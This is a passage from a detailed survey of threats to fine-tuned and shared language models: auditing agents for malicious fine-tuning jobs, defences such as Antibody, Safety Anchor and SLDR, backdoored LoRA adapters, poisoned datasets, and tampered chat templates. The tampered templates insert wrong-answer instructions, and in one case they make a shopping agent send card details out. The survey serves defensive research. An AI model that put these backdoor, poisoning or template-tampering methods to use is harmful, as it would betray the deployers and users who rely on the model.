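The five harmless jobs were chosen to be difficult cases. They used general instructions (the Alpaca dataset), the HelpSteer dataset, questions about proteins and disease, instructions in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching, which does not cause emergent misalignment.

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) with no extra training. It had up to six tools:

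- reading individual training examples
- getting a summary of the whole file from a smaller model, with suspicious examples copied out
- sending the same prompt to the original and fine-tuned models
- running HEx-PHI, a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- running the same benchmark with the requests altered to fit a suspected attack
- writing and running Python code

The auditor typically began with the training file. If it noticed an unusual system prompt, for example, it could put that prompt before a harmful request and compare the two models' answers. Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted jobs that scored at or above a threshold as malicious. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set. The whole study included more than 1,400 audits.

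These are some of the detection rates, with the threshold set to allow a false positive rate (the share of harmless audits wrongly flagged) of 1% or 5%:

| Tools | Detected at 1% | Detected at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark alone | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading examples alone | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading examples and querying models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus altered benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
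| The same, plus file summary | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With the full set of tools in the last row, the auditor detected each attack at least some of the time at a 1% false positive rate. It worked out both encodings from the examples and used them to get harmful replies, though it found one much harder than the other. It did worst on the number sequences, where the file contains almost no evidence of the attack.

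More tools did not always help, because they also let the auditor find real but minor weaknesses in some harmless models, which raised their scores. The Kashmiri model, for instance, sometimes failed to refuse a harmful request, though its answers were not much use. A good enough auditor can also jailbreak a harmless model and blame the fine-tuning. With only 100 harmless audits per set of tools, a 1% limit allows one false alarm, so a couple of harmless audits with top scores can leave no usable threshold. This probably explains the drop to 4.2%, since the last three sets of tools perform almost equally well at the 5% limit.

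For the same reason, the 1% figure is imprecise. One false alarm in 100 audits is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and the 100 audits were repeated audits of only five jobs.

Combining audits was more promising. Egler and colleagues had ten auditors examine a job and gave their reports to an eleventh, which investigated further and set the final score. With only the tools for reading examples and querying models, this detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor. A basic single audit cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120, so a provider could afford ten.

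An attacker who expects an audit could write training examples that confuse or distract the auditor. The researchers tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they think a more skilled attacker might succeed.

### What the false positive rate means for human review

A 1% false positive rate sounds low, but malicious jobs are probably rare, and then most alarms are false. Suppose that a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 of them are malicious. At the best rates in the study, the auditor catches 10 × 0.562, or about 6, and misses about 4. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless jobs, which is about 100. The share of flagged jobs that are malicious is therefore

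5.62 / (5.62 + 99.9) ≈ 5.3%

or about one in 19. At a 5% false positive rate, the auditor would still catch about 6 malicious jobs but would flag 500 harmless ones, and only one alarm in 84 would be real.

Automatically blocking every flagged job would turn away about 100 honest customers to stop 6 attackers, so a flag is better used to start a human review. The auditor makes that review manageable by reducing the number of jobs to check from 10,000 to about 106. At an hour each, that is nearly three weeks' work for one person, most of it spent clearing honest customers. The reviewer also has to recognise the few real attacks, whose training examples may all look harmless. For this, the auditor's written report matters as much as its score, because it can include the exact request that made the fine-tuned model misbehave, so the reviewer can repeat the test.

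Repeating the audit helps only with random errors. If some feature of a harmless file leads to a high score in one audit, it may do the same in the next. In the study, the protein dataset scored high because the auditor mistook it for false medical information, and ordinary data from a hospital or laboratory might be misjudged in the same way every time.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, someone who submitted three jobs from separate accounts would get at least one through 82% of the time (1 − 0.562³). Providers would therefore benefit from investigating the customer behind a confirmed malicious job, including any linked accounts, as well as deleting the model.

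### Comparing the model before and after training

Auditing by conversation can miss behaviour that the auditor never thinks to ask about. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds an adapter that makes the fine-tuned model describe what it has learned, and another program reduces the answers to five likely behaviours. In tests on nine models trained with encoded data, the hidden behaviour was among the five 57.8% of the time on average, and appeared at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter's training included nothing like these encodings. The 57.8% isn't directly comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%, which was measured with a limit on false alarms.

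Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, doesn't need the model to write anything. The method runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and subtracts one set of activations from the other, giving a difference Δh for each prompt. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Wang and colleagues used to find personas, breaks Δh into components. CANARY discards those that mostly reflect writing style, rebuilds the difference from the rest and takes its squared length as the score:

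S = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh)))‖²

Enc and Dec are the autoencoder's encoder and decoder, and mask removes the style components. A job is suspicious if its average score is much higher than that of a harmless fine-tune.

Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into otherwise harmless training data and measured detection performance by AUROC, the probability that a contaminated model scores higher than a clean one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation). On Qwen2.5-0.5B (2024), CANARY scored 1.000 when only 1% of the examples were harmful. A method that looked for harm in the model's output found none until the share reached 7.5%. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random text gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so CANARY's high score was not the result of detecting just any change in the model.

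These results are strong, but the four models Parekh tested were very small, with between 0.5 and 2 billion parameters. Youstra and colleagues used one with 70 billion, and Parekh calls scaling up the most important open problem. One of the four, SmolLM2-1.7B, reached only about 0.82 because its scores varied widely even after clean training. The proposed alarm threshold allows a false positive rate of up to 2.5%, so in the example of 10,000 jobs, people might have to check as many as 250 harmless ones.

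CANARY was also weaker when Parekh trained a rank-4 adapter instead of the whole model, with AUROC falling to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh argues that a small adapter also limits how much harm an attacker can implant. This gives fine-tuning services little reassurance, because Davies and colleagues describe low-rank training as the usual method on these services, and their attack worked through one.

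## Keeping a model safe while customers train it

A provider that can't reliably detect harmful training jobs can still limit the damage they do. It can harden the model before training, change how it learns from the customer's file, repair it afterwards, or filter its replies once it is in use.

The options depend on who controls the training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) separates a provider who runs the job, and can freeze some of the weights, from a defender who has only the original and the compromised model. Freezing helped when harmful examples had got into a file by accident, but not against an attacker who chose how much of the file was harmful. When the attacker holds the weights, the provider has even less control:

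| Stage | What the provider does | If the attacker holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Hardens the original model | The attacker can keep training until the hardening fails |
| During training | Changes the loss or the updates | The attacker can leave this out |
| After training | Trains the model to refuse again | The attacker can skip the repair or undo it |
| In use | Checks requests and replies with a separate filter | The attacker can run the model without the filter |

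Most of the studies below mixed harmful examples into the training data for an ordinary task. They report how often the model then gave harmful replies to harmful requests, as judged by a classifier, and how well it did the task. The classifiers and requests vary between studies, so their figures are not directly comparable.

### Before training: a flatter loss

Training lowers the loss by following its slope, and a steeper slope produces a bigger update. If the loss on harmful examples is high but almost flat around the original model, the first harmful examples in a customer's file will barely change it. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, try to put the model in such a place. They measure steepness as

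S(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), for all φ within distance ρ of θ

where θ is the model's weights and L_harm is the loss on a set of harmful examples that the provider holds. S is the most that an attacker could lower the harmful loss by moving the weights a short distance ρ. The method estimates S by taking one step in the harmful direction. It then trains on ordinary safety data, adding a push to reduce S whenever the safety data doesn't reduce it enough. It also trains the model to keep refusing after the simulated harmful step.

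*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that this kind of hardening needs no access to the customer's data and adds no computation when the model is in use. Hardening may also protect against training data that weakens refusals without being openly harmful, which a filter on the training file would let through.

Nguyen and colleagues tested each part of their method on Llama-2-7B, using 1,000 training examples, of which 80% were school maths problems and 20% were harmful. Flattening the loss cut harmful replies from 23.9% to 13.0%, and maths accuracy rose from 10.9% to 16.0%. But small harmful updates can still add up over a long job, so the method has a second part that works during training.

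### During training: weights and anchors

The second part of Antibody gives less weight to examples that the model would rather refuse. For each request x, it compares the probability of the customer's reply y with that of a stock refusal y_r:

r = log [p(y | x) / p(y_r | x)]

It then turns the scores in each batch of examples into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights differ. If a batch has a harmless example with r = 2 and a harmful one with r = −2, then with τ = 1 the harmless example gets 98% of the weight and the harmful one gets 2%. So the model learns little from a harmful answer as long as it still tends to refuse the request. If its refusals weaken during training, the weights become less useful, so the method first makes the refusals harder to weaken.

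Adding the weights cut harmful replies in the maths test to 4.4%, and the full method cut them to 1.2%, with 15.1% accuracy. Across four tasks, the average share of harmful replies fell from 33.6% to 7.0% with no loss in average task performance. The method did worst on general instructions, where 24.2% of replies were still harmful and the task score fell from 61.4% to 58.1%. Open-ended instructions may be harder to tell apart from harmful requests than maths problems are. Training on general instructions also made 100 passes through the data instead of 20.

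A single weight for each example also can't keep the harmless part of an example and discard the rest. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) describes an attack that puts harmful content inside otherwise harmless examples.

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) constrain the model itself instead of weighting the data. They first showed that keeping the weights close to their original values does not reliably keep a model safe. In one test on harmful data, the rate of harmful replies rose from 8% to 73% between training steps 60 and 600, although the distance from the original weights hardly changed. A large model has so many weights that training can produce the same behaviour through different weight changes.

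Every route has to pass through the final hidden state, the list of numbers that the last layer produces. The model scores each possible next token t by multiplying this state, h, with a fixed list of numbers for that token:

score(t) = h · w_t

Before training, the provider runs a few harmful requests, called anchors, through the original model and records the final hidden state for each. During training, it adds a penalty for moving away from those states:

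loss = customer's loss + λ × average of ‖h(x′) − h_ref(x′)‖²

Here x′ is an anchor, h_ref is its recorded state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With eight anchors and λ = 50, the average rate of harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B (2024) fell from 70.7% to 5.7% across four tasks. Average task performance was 78.2% with the defence and 78.1% without it, and training used about 7% more resources. Setting λ to 200 lowered accuracy on one task from 94.6% to 92.9%.

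In one test, even a single anchor cut harmful replies from 67.8% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues found that different kinds of harmful requests produce similar final states, so holding one in place affects the others. Applying the penalty to an earlier layer left harmful replies above 50%, because later layers could undo its effect.

The anchored state comes at the end of the request, so it directly controls only the start of the reply. It may therefore not stop the refuse-then-comply attack by Kazdan and colleagues, which keeps the opening refusal and changes what follows. Lu and colleagues don't include that attack in their main experiments. They note that their method can preserve only the refusals the original model had, and that it doesn't stop jailbreaks.

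Both studies also tested Booster, an earlier hardening method similar to the first part of Antibody. Nguyen and colleagues found that Booster cut harmful replies from 33.6% to 19.0% on average, whereas Lu and colleagues measured a fall only from 70.7% to 62.3%. The studies used different models and different proportions of harmful data. A defence may not work as well on a provider's own models as in the paper that introduced it.

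### After training: repairing the model

Repairing a model's safety can take very little data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples, and it then complied with 95.5% of harmful requests. After ten passes of training on one example of a refusal, the rate fell to zero. The same repair cut the rate from more than 98% to 16.4% for Mistral-7B and 10.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, slightly below their rates before any fine-tuning. It also worked on a Llama model trained to refuse and then comply.

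Zhang, He and colleagues also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, which required at least ten examples. Harmless training on database queries had raised the success rate of attacks on the model from 0% to 12.4%. The repair returned that rate to 0% and lowered the model's score on the queries only from 100 to 99.8.

They explain this by looking at the gradient, the set of weight changes computed from a training example. A large model's gradient could point in thousands of independent directions, but a refusal example's gradient lies mostly in a few. In Llama-3.1-8B, 20 directions accounted for 92% of its squared size. Different refusals push the weights in similar directions, nearly opposite to those of harmful examples, so one refusal can have much of the effect of many. The choice of refusal still matters. On Llama-2, a general refusal eliminated harmful compliance, but a refusal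 about malware left it at 16.4%.

Single-example repair did less well in a later test. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied it to a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on a sentiment task with 10% harmful data. After the repair, harmful replies fell from 11.4% to 3.9% on requests from the same source as the harmful data, but rose from 11.0–15.8% to 15.5–22.5% on three other sets of requests. One of those sets was HEx-PHI, which Zhang, He and colleagues had also used. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, because the two teams used different training data and classifiers, and the second team was comparing the repair with its own competing method.

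That method, SLDR, repairs only two layers and uses the repair only when a request looks harmful:

1. Before the customer trains the model, the provider scales one layer's weights up and down by a fraction α (10% or 20%). It counts refusals each time, using harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill time".
2. Each layer's score is the number of refusals after scaling up, minus the number after scaling down, divided by α. The provider keeps the higher score from the two values of α, then selects the layers with the highest and lowest scores overall.
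3. After the customer's training, the provider trains an adapter on those two layers with 100 examples of safe replies to harmful requests.
4. In use, software compares the model's activations for each new request with those for known harmful and harmless prompts. It switches the adapter on if the request is closer to the harmful ones.

On the sentiment task, SLDR cut harmful replies from an average of 11.5% to 0.1% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 92.3%. The switching step protects accuracy. On a news classification task, accuracy was 84.3% when software switched the adapter on selectively and 72.7% when the adapter stayed on for every request.

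The choice of layers seems less important, and most of the benefit may come from the repair training itself. When an adapter was trained on the other layers, only 0.9% of replies were harmful on Qwen2.5 and 0.2% on Mistral. SLDR also did little against jailbreaks. When harmful requests were written in Zulu, 61.5% of replies were harmful, compared with 66.8% without a defence.

### Why defences erode

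Someone who holds a model's weights can keep training it past the point where a defence's designers stopped testing. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defences that a provider can build into a model before releasing it. Twelve are mainly meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three are meant to make harmful training ruin the model's general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

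All 15 prepare for a limited attack. One family of methods, for example, trains the model to minimise

max L_align(θ + δ), for all changes δ within a fixed limit

where L_align is low when the model is safe and useful. This protects the model against the worst change within the limit, but longer training can make a bigger change. Other methods simulate one or a few steps of an attack, as the first part of Antibody does, and an attacker can take thousands. Once the weights are out, nothing enforces the limit.

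To test this, the researchers applied six of the defences to each of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each update). They compared these 72 runs with the same attacks on undefended models. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, the 0-to-1 score that Murphy and colleagues used, and general ability with questions from four standard tests.

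The model became more harmful in all 72 runs. The average increase was 0.372, but the smallest was only 0.022, so comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences had made almost no difference by the end of the runs. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

Some attacks also reduced the model's general ability. Qwen3-8B with a defence called VAA ended at 0.241 for harmfulness, but its general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. VAA kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but it lowered the model's general ability. Before the attack, the defended Zephyr scored 0.425 and the undefended one scored 0.664.

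Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting once, used one harmful dataset, and did not test methods that try to erase harmful information from the model's activations. Their results don't show whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack. Still, their 72 runs on four models are good evidence against treating resistance to a short attack as lasting protection.

Defences can also weaken when the provider runs the training. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested four methods that work during training. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B after training on 100 harmful examples:

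| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| SafeTune: mixes in safety examples | 25.4% | 36.3% | 64.7% |
| Lisa: alternates between safety and customer data | 12.0% | 26.5% | 55.8% |
| BackdoorAlign: ties refusals to a secret trigger | 10.0% | 15.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepAlign: limits changes to the opening tokens | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |

A provider can limit the number of passes over the training data, though not once an attacker has the weights. But honest customers may need many passes, because accuracy on their task often keeps improving with more training. Zhang, Ma and colleagues propose removing the part of each update that conflicts with the main safety directions, and report that this preserves safety even in long training, with little loss of performance on the customer's task.

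Antibody and Safety Anchor also held up better in their designers' tests. Antibody kept harmful replies below 10% for up to 100 passes on maths data, though harmful replies rose significantly at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Safety Anchor held up for 50 passes. Zloczower and colleagues tested neither defence. An attacker with the weights could also leave out the parts of these defences that operate during training.

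### Filters outside the model

Fine-tuning changes only the weights included in the training job. A provider can put a filter outside the tuned model, usually a separate classifier with its own weights. The filter scores each request and reply together for harm and blocks the reply if the score is above a threshold. The customer's training changes how likely the model is to write a given reply, but the filter still gives the same request and reply the same score. The customer therefore can't train the filter away, even if the tuned model has stopped refusing altogether.

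But the customer can train the model to write harmful replies that the filter doesn't recognise, as Davies and colleagues' hidden codes and the refuse-then-comply attack showed. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful replies, but also more legitimate ones. The bank's assistant might then fail to answer someone who asks how a common fraud works.

The switching step in SLDR also runs while the model is in use, but the customer's data can affect it because it reads activations from the tuned model, whose weights that data has changed. A separate filter avoids this problem, but either one protects users only if whoever runs the model keeps it on.

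### What providers now offer

OpenAI is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning in steps. It barred newcomers in May 2026, then on 2 July barred organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Everyone else can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 retire along with any models tuned from them. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

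In an email to developers about the closure of self-serve fine-tuning, OpenAI said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The company did not present the closure as a security measure, and neither the quoted passages nor its published timeline mentions misuse. The closure will still remove a route that attackers could use.

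Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. Amazon and Microsoft have screened training files, but Google did not when Murphy and colleagues tested its service.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), updated on 15 July, covers the company's own model weights and any modified versions, including their use through Tinker, its fine-tuning platform. It forbids customers from disabling or removing safeguards to produce prohibited content, and makes them responsible for what others do with the models through their products. These are contract terms, so they give the company grounds to act against a customer but don't technically prevent customers from removing safeguards through training.

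Some services give customers the finished weights. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes one that the cloud company Crusoe announced in July. Customers choose an open-weight model, upload their data and get a tuned model they can run on Crusoe's machines or download and run anywhere. A service like this could screen the data, use a defence such as Safety Anchor during training and repair the model before delivery. Once the customer downloads the model, the service could no longer filter its replies or prevent the customer from training it again.

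## Hidden behaviour in shared adapters, datasets and chat templates

A deployer that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't need a fine-tuning service, but it often relies on files that strangers made. The deployer is the victim if one of those files contains a backdoor, which stays hidden until a trigger such as a phrase or topic appears.

### How strangers' files get into a product

Adapters are small and easy to share. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, says that public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of them and that users often deploy one after only a quick check. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) says that most adapters come from individual developers, and argues that people would use malicious copies of useful adapters because they mainly want something that works and is easy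 to get.

A business with too few examples of its own may train on a ready-made dataset instead. It may also use a merged model, which combines several fine-tuned models by adding up their weight changes. If θ_base is the original model's weights and θᵢ the weights of the i-th fine-tuned model, then

θ_merged = θ_base + Σ cᵢ (θᵢ − θ_base)

where cᵢ sets how much each model contributes. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) treats a backdoor as a weight change of the same kind. Adding it to a model implants the backdoor, and subtracting it weakens the backdoor, so one bad contributor can pass a backdoor to the merged model along with a useful skill.

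The chat template, the small program that formats a conversation for the model, is easier to overlook. Providers typically release full-size weights, and volunteers make the compressed versions that many people run. GGUF, a popular format for these versions, stores the template and the weights in one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026.

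### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that has learned a conditional rule. For a request x, a reply y and a trigger T:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T
p(y | x) = p_normal(y | x) if it does not

A poisoned training set contains examples of both cases, and the model gets the lowest loss by learning both. Nobody has to write the rule in code, so a reviewer can't find it by reading the code.

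A test without the trigger measures only normal behaviour, and adding more ordinary questions helps little. If the trigger phrase occurs in one in a million ordinary requests, a test of 10,000 such requests has about a 1% chance of including it.

Further safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Anthropic researchers found that backdoors persisted through several kinds of safety training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one kind, adversarial training, made them harder to detect.

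### Poisoned adapters and merged models

In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for school maths problems on data that was 5% poisoned. They used five known backdoor methods on each of three models from 2023 and 2024. The backdoors were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger.

| Base model | Attack success rate with trigger | Maths accuracy, poisoned adapters | Maths accuracy, clean adapter |
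|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 59.7% | 61.7% |

A deployer who tested only the maths would have had no reason to reject the poisoned adapters.

Lelle's experiments show that an attacker may need very few poisoned examples to plant a backdoor. The adapter turned Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024) into a prompt injection filter, and the backdoor was meant to make the filter let attacks through if they included a certain phrase. With 10 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, this worked 1.7% of the time. With 20 it worked 73% of the time on average, and with 25 it worked every time. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.7% with either no poisoned examples or 25. In a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the backdoor worked reliably with only 15.

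These are small models and narrow tasks. When Li and colleagues retested several attacks, some that had worked on older models were much less effective on newer ones.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes one attack in which several models are harmless separately but form a backdoored model when merged. The attacker must control all the specialised models, which may be unrealistic, but a deployer should still test the merged model as well as its parts.

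### How clean data can strengthen a poisoned dataset

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that mixing a suspect dataset with clean data can increase the risk from poisoned examples, even though they become a smaller share of the total.

In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B (2025) to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing a particular user name. The lists contained no German, but the researchers hoped they would still pass on the habit, as in the number-sequence attack that the auditing agent struggled to detect. A fresh copy of the model trained on the lists never answered in German, even when a prompt included the name.

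The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt included the name, and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the difference.

They found the same pattern in other experiments. All these rates are with the trigger present:

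| Hidden behaviour | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering in German, Gemma-3-4B | 0% | 98.7% |
| Adopting a 19th-century persona, after training on outdated bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned replies, after training on examples of cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading marked digits, in a small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

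Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data removes an ambiguity about what the hidden behaviour depends on. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so either could account for the behaviour. The model tends to associate the behaviour with the task, which is more prominent, and the behaviour then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the explanation.

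They express this in a simple regression model. The share of the behaviour that the trained model shows when it sees the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. Unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

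Dilution is therefore an unreliable remedy, and a deployer's own data may be the worst choice for it. Suppose the bank buys a set of support conversations, trains a trial model on it and finds nothing wrong. If the bank then adds several thousand of its own conversations, which have the same task and format but no trigger, it may create the contrast between conversations with and without the trigger that the backdoor depends on.

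Unrelated data is not a reliable fix either. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions kept the rate of German answers at zero, but replacing only half was less effective. The model then still answered in German 28.4% of the time with one set of replies and 10.4% with another, down from 33.6%. In the cheating experiment, even general instructions raised misalignment somewhat, to 9.7%.

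Clean data weakens some poisons, but in other studies it has made little difference. Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, mostly with adapters, on poison they made themselves. Their results still show that training a model on a dataset by itself can't establish that the dataset is safe, because its effect can depend on what the deployer adds later. The researchers suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing datasets. They haven't tested this as a defence, though deleting the names from every example eliminated the German answers.

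### Tampered chat templates

An attacker can change a model's behaviour by editing its chat template, without training anything. The template runs every time the model is called and can put text ahead of the deployer's system prompt. Fogel and colleagues altered templates to check the user's latest message for an everyday phrase and, if it was there, insert an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Otherwise, the altered template produced the same output as the original. The attacker doesn't have to be present, because an ordinary user will eventually type the phrase.

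The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions per condition. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% with the original template and no trigger phrase to 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger phrase. Using only the altered template or only the trigger phrase changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average.

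Agents can do more damage than a chatbot that gives wrong answers. In all four triggered runs of one demonstration, a shopping agent reached a checkout page, sent made-up card details to the researchers' server, and then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three runs that never reached a checkout. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 61% and 69% of the time on two models but 19% on a third, which often ran out of room while reasoning or concentrated on the user's task. Defences against prompt injection helped little, because they inspect web pages and messages, while the inserted text arrives as a system instruction.

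### Checks on shared files

A digital signature lets a deployer confirm who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. Fogel and colleagues found that people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or records of how they were made. Hugging Face's automated scans failed to flag the altered templates, and neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models, had committed to a fix when the researchers published. Signatures would expose a tampered copy of a known provider's model. They would help less with an adapter from an unknown developer, who can sign a poisoned file.

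Chat templates are easier to check than adapters or datasets because they are readable text, and a program can compare one line by line with the provider's official version. This comparison reveals any inserted condition, but it also picks up legitimate changes, which are so common that a hub that flagged every difference would raise too many false alarms. Fogel and colleagues instead propose scanning for templates that test the user's words and then insert instructions. An attacker who expects such a scan can disguise the logic. A deployer that needs no changes could avoid the problem by using the official template.

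Huo and colleagues compare a model with and without the adapter by running harmful and harmless requests through both versions. In each layer, they subtract the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones, which gives a "refusal direction". On Llama-3.1-8B, five poisoned adapters moved this direction much further than a clean adapter did. The method then pushes activations back towards the original direction while the model is in use. This cut the average attack success rate to between 39% and 50% on the three models, which still leaves a working backdoor, and reduced maths accuracy by at most about two points. When the attacker trained the adapter to keep its refusal direction close to the original, the average reduction in attack success fell from 56% to 21.5%.

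In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the two models still differ. Prompts related to the trigger for the hidden behaviour often stand out, so a defender can narrow down what the trigger is about without guessing the exact phrase. This requires test prompts close enough to the trigger, and the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of them.

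Some methods examine only the adapter's weights, which would make it practical to screen thousands of files. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% accuracy on three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Lelle's weight check also separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, its AUROC fell to 0.65 because random differences between training runs outweighed the effect of the poison. A hub would probably have to calibrate such a check for each base model.

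**Searching for triggers.** Lelle also added candidate phrases to the start of test inputs and looked for unusual changes in the filter's answers. When the candidates included phrases similar to the trigger, this method caught all 30 poisoned adapters and flagged none of the 4 clean ones. Without similar phrases, it caught 25 or 26, depending on the statistic used. The backdoor responded to phrases that shared a distinctive word with the trigger, but much less to phrases that shared only the trigger's structure, so a defender has to guess roughly the right words.

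Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft extract candidate triggers from the model itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and will often reproduce them when given only the opening of an empty user message. Their scanner collects 510 outputs, finds recurring strings and tests whether any of them changes the model's attention and makes its replies unusually predictable. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

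*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. The scanner also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model.

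Triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular date or situation, may be harder to recover than fixed phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to such a trigger, and succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors a small part of the adapter during use and rejects inputs that cause unusual spikes in activity, so it doesn't need to find the trigger. The paper acknowledges that attackers might train an adapter to smooth out those spikes.

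## Generation settings that leak information or override the model

Developers who never fine-tune a model or load an adapter can still customise it in smaller ways. Most of these are settings sent with each request, which affect how the model chooses words or how much the service reveals about that choice. Fine-tuning services also report how well training is going as it runs. Researchers have shown that some of these features leak information and that others can override refusals. Providers have since restricted several of them, which also limits what honest developers can do.

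### Token bias and returned probabilities

Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. Software then converts the logits into probabilities. Token bias lets a developer add a number to any token's logit first. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and bᵢ is its bias, then

p(i) = exp(zᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + bⱼ)

OpenAI describes token biases ranging from −100, which usually blocks a token, to 100, which all but forces it. It gives the example of making the word "microwave" appear more often on a site for microwave recipes. A bias of 1 often had no effect and 10 produced the word too often, so OpenAI settled on 5. A bias of 5 multiplies a token's odds by e⁵, or about 148, which would raise a probability of 0.1% to about 13%.

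Some services also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which developers use as a rough measure of confidence. For example, if the bank's assistant sorted messages into "fraud" and "other", the bank could send any message whose label had a probability below 90% to a member of staff.

### Extracting a model's final layer

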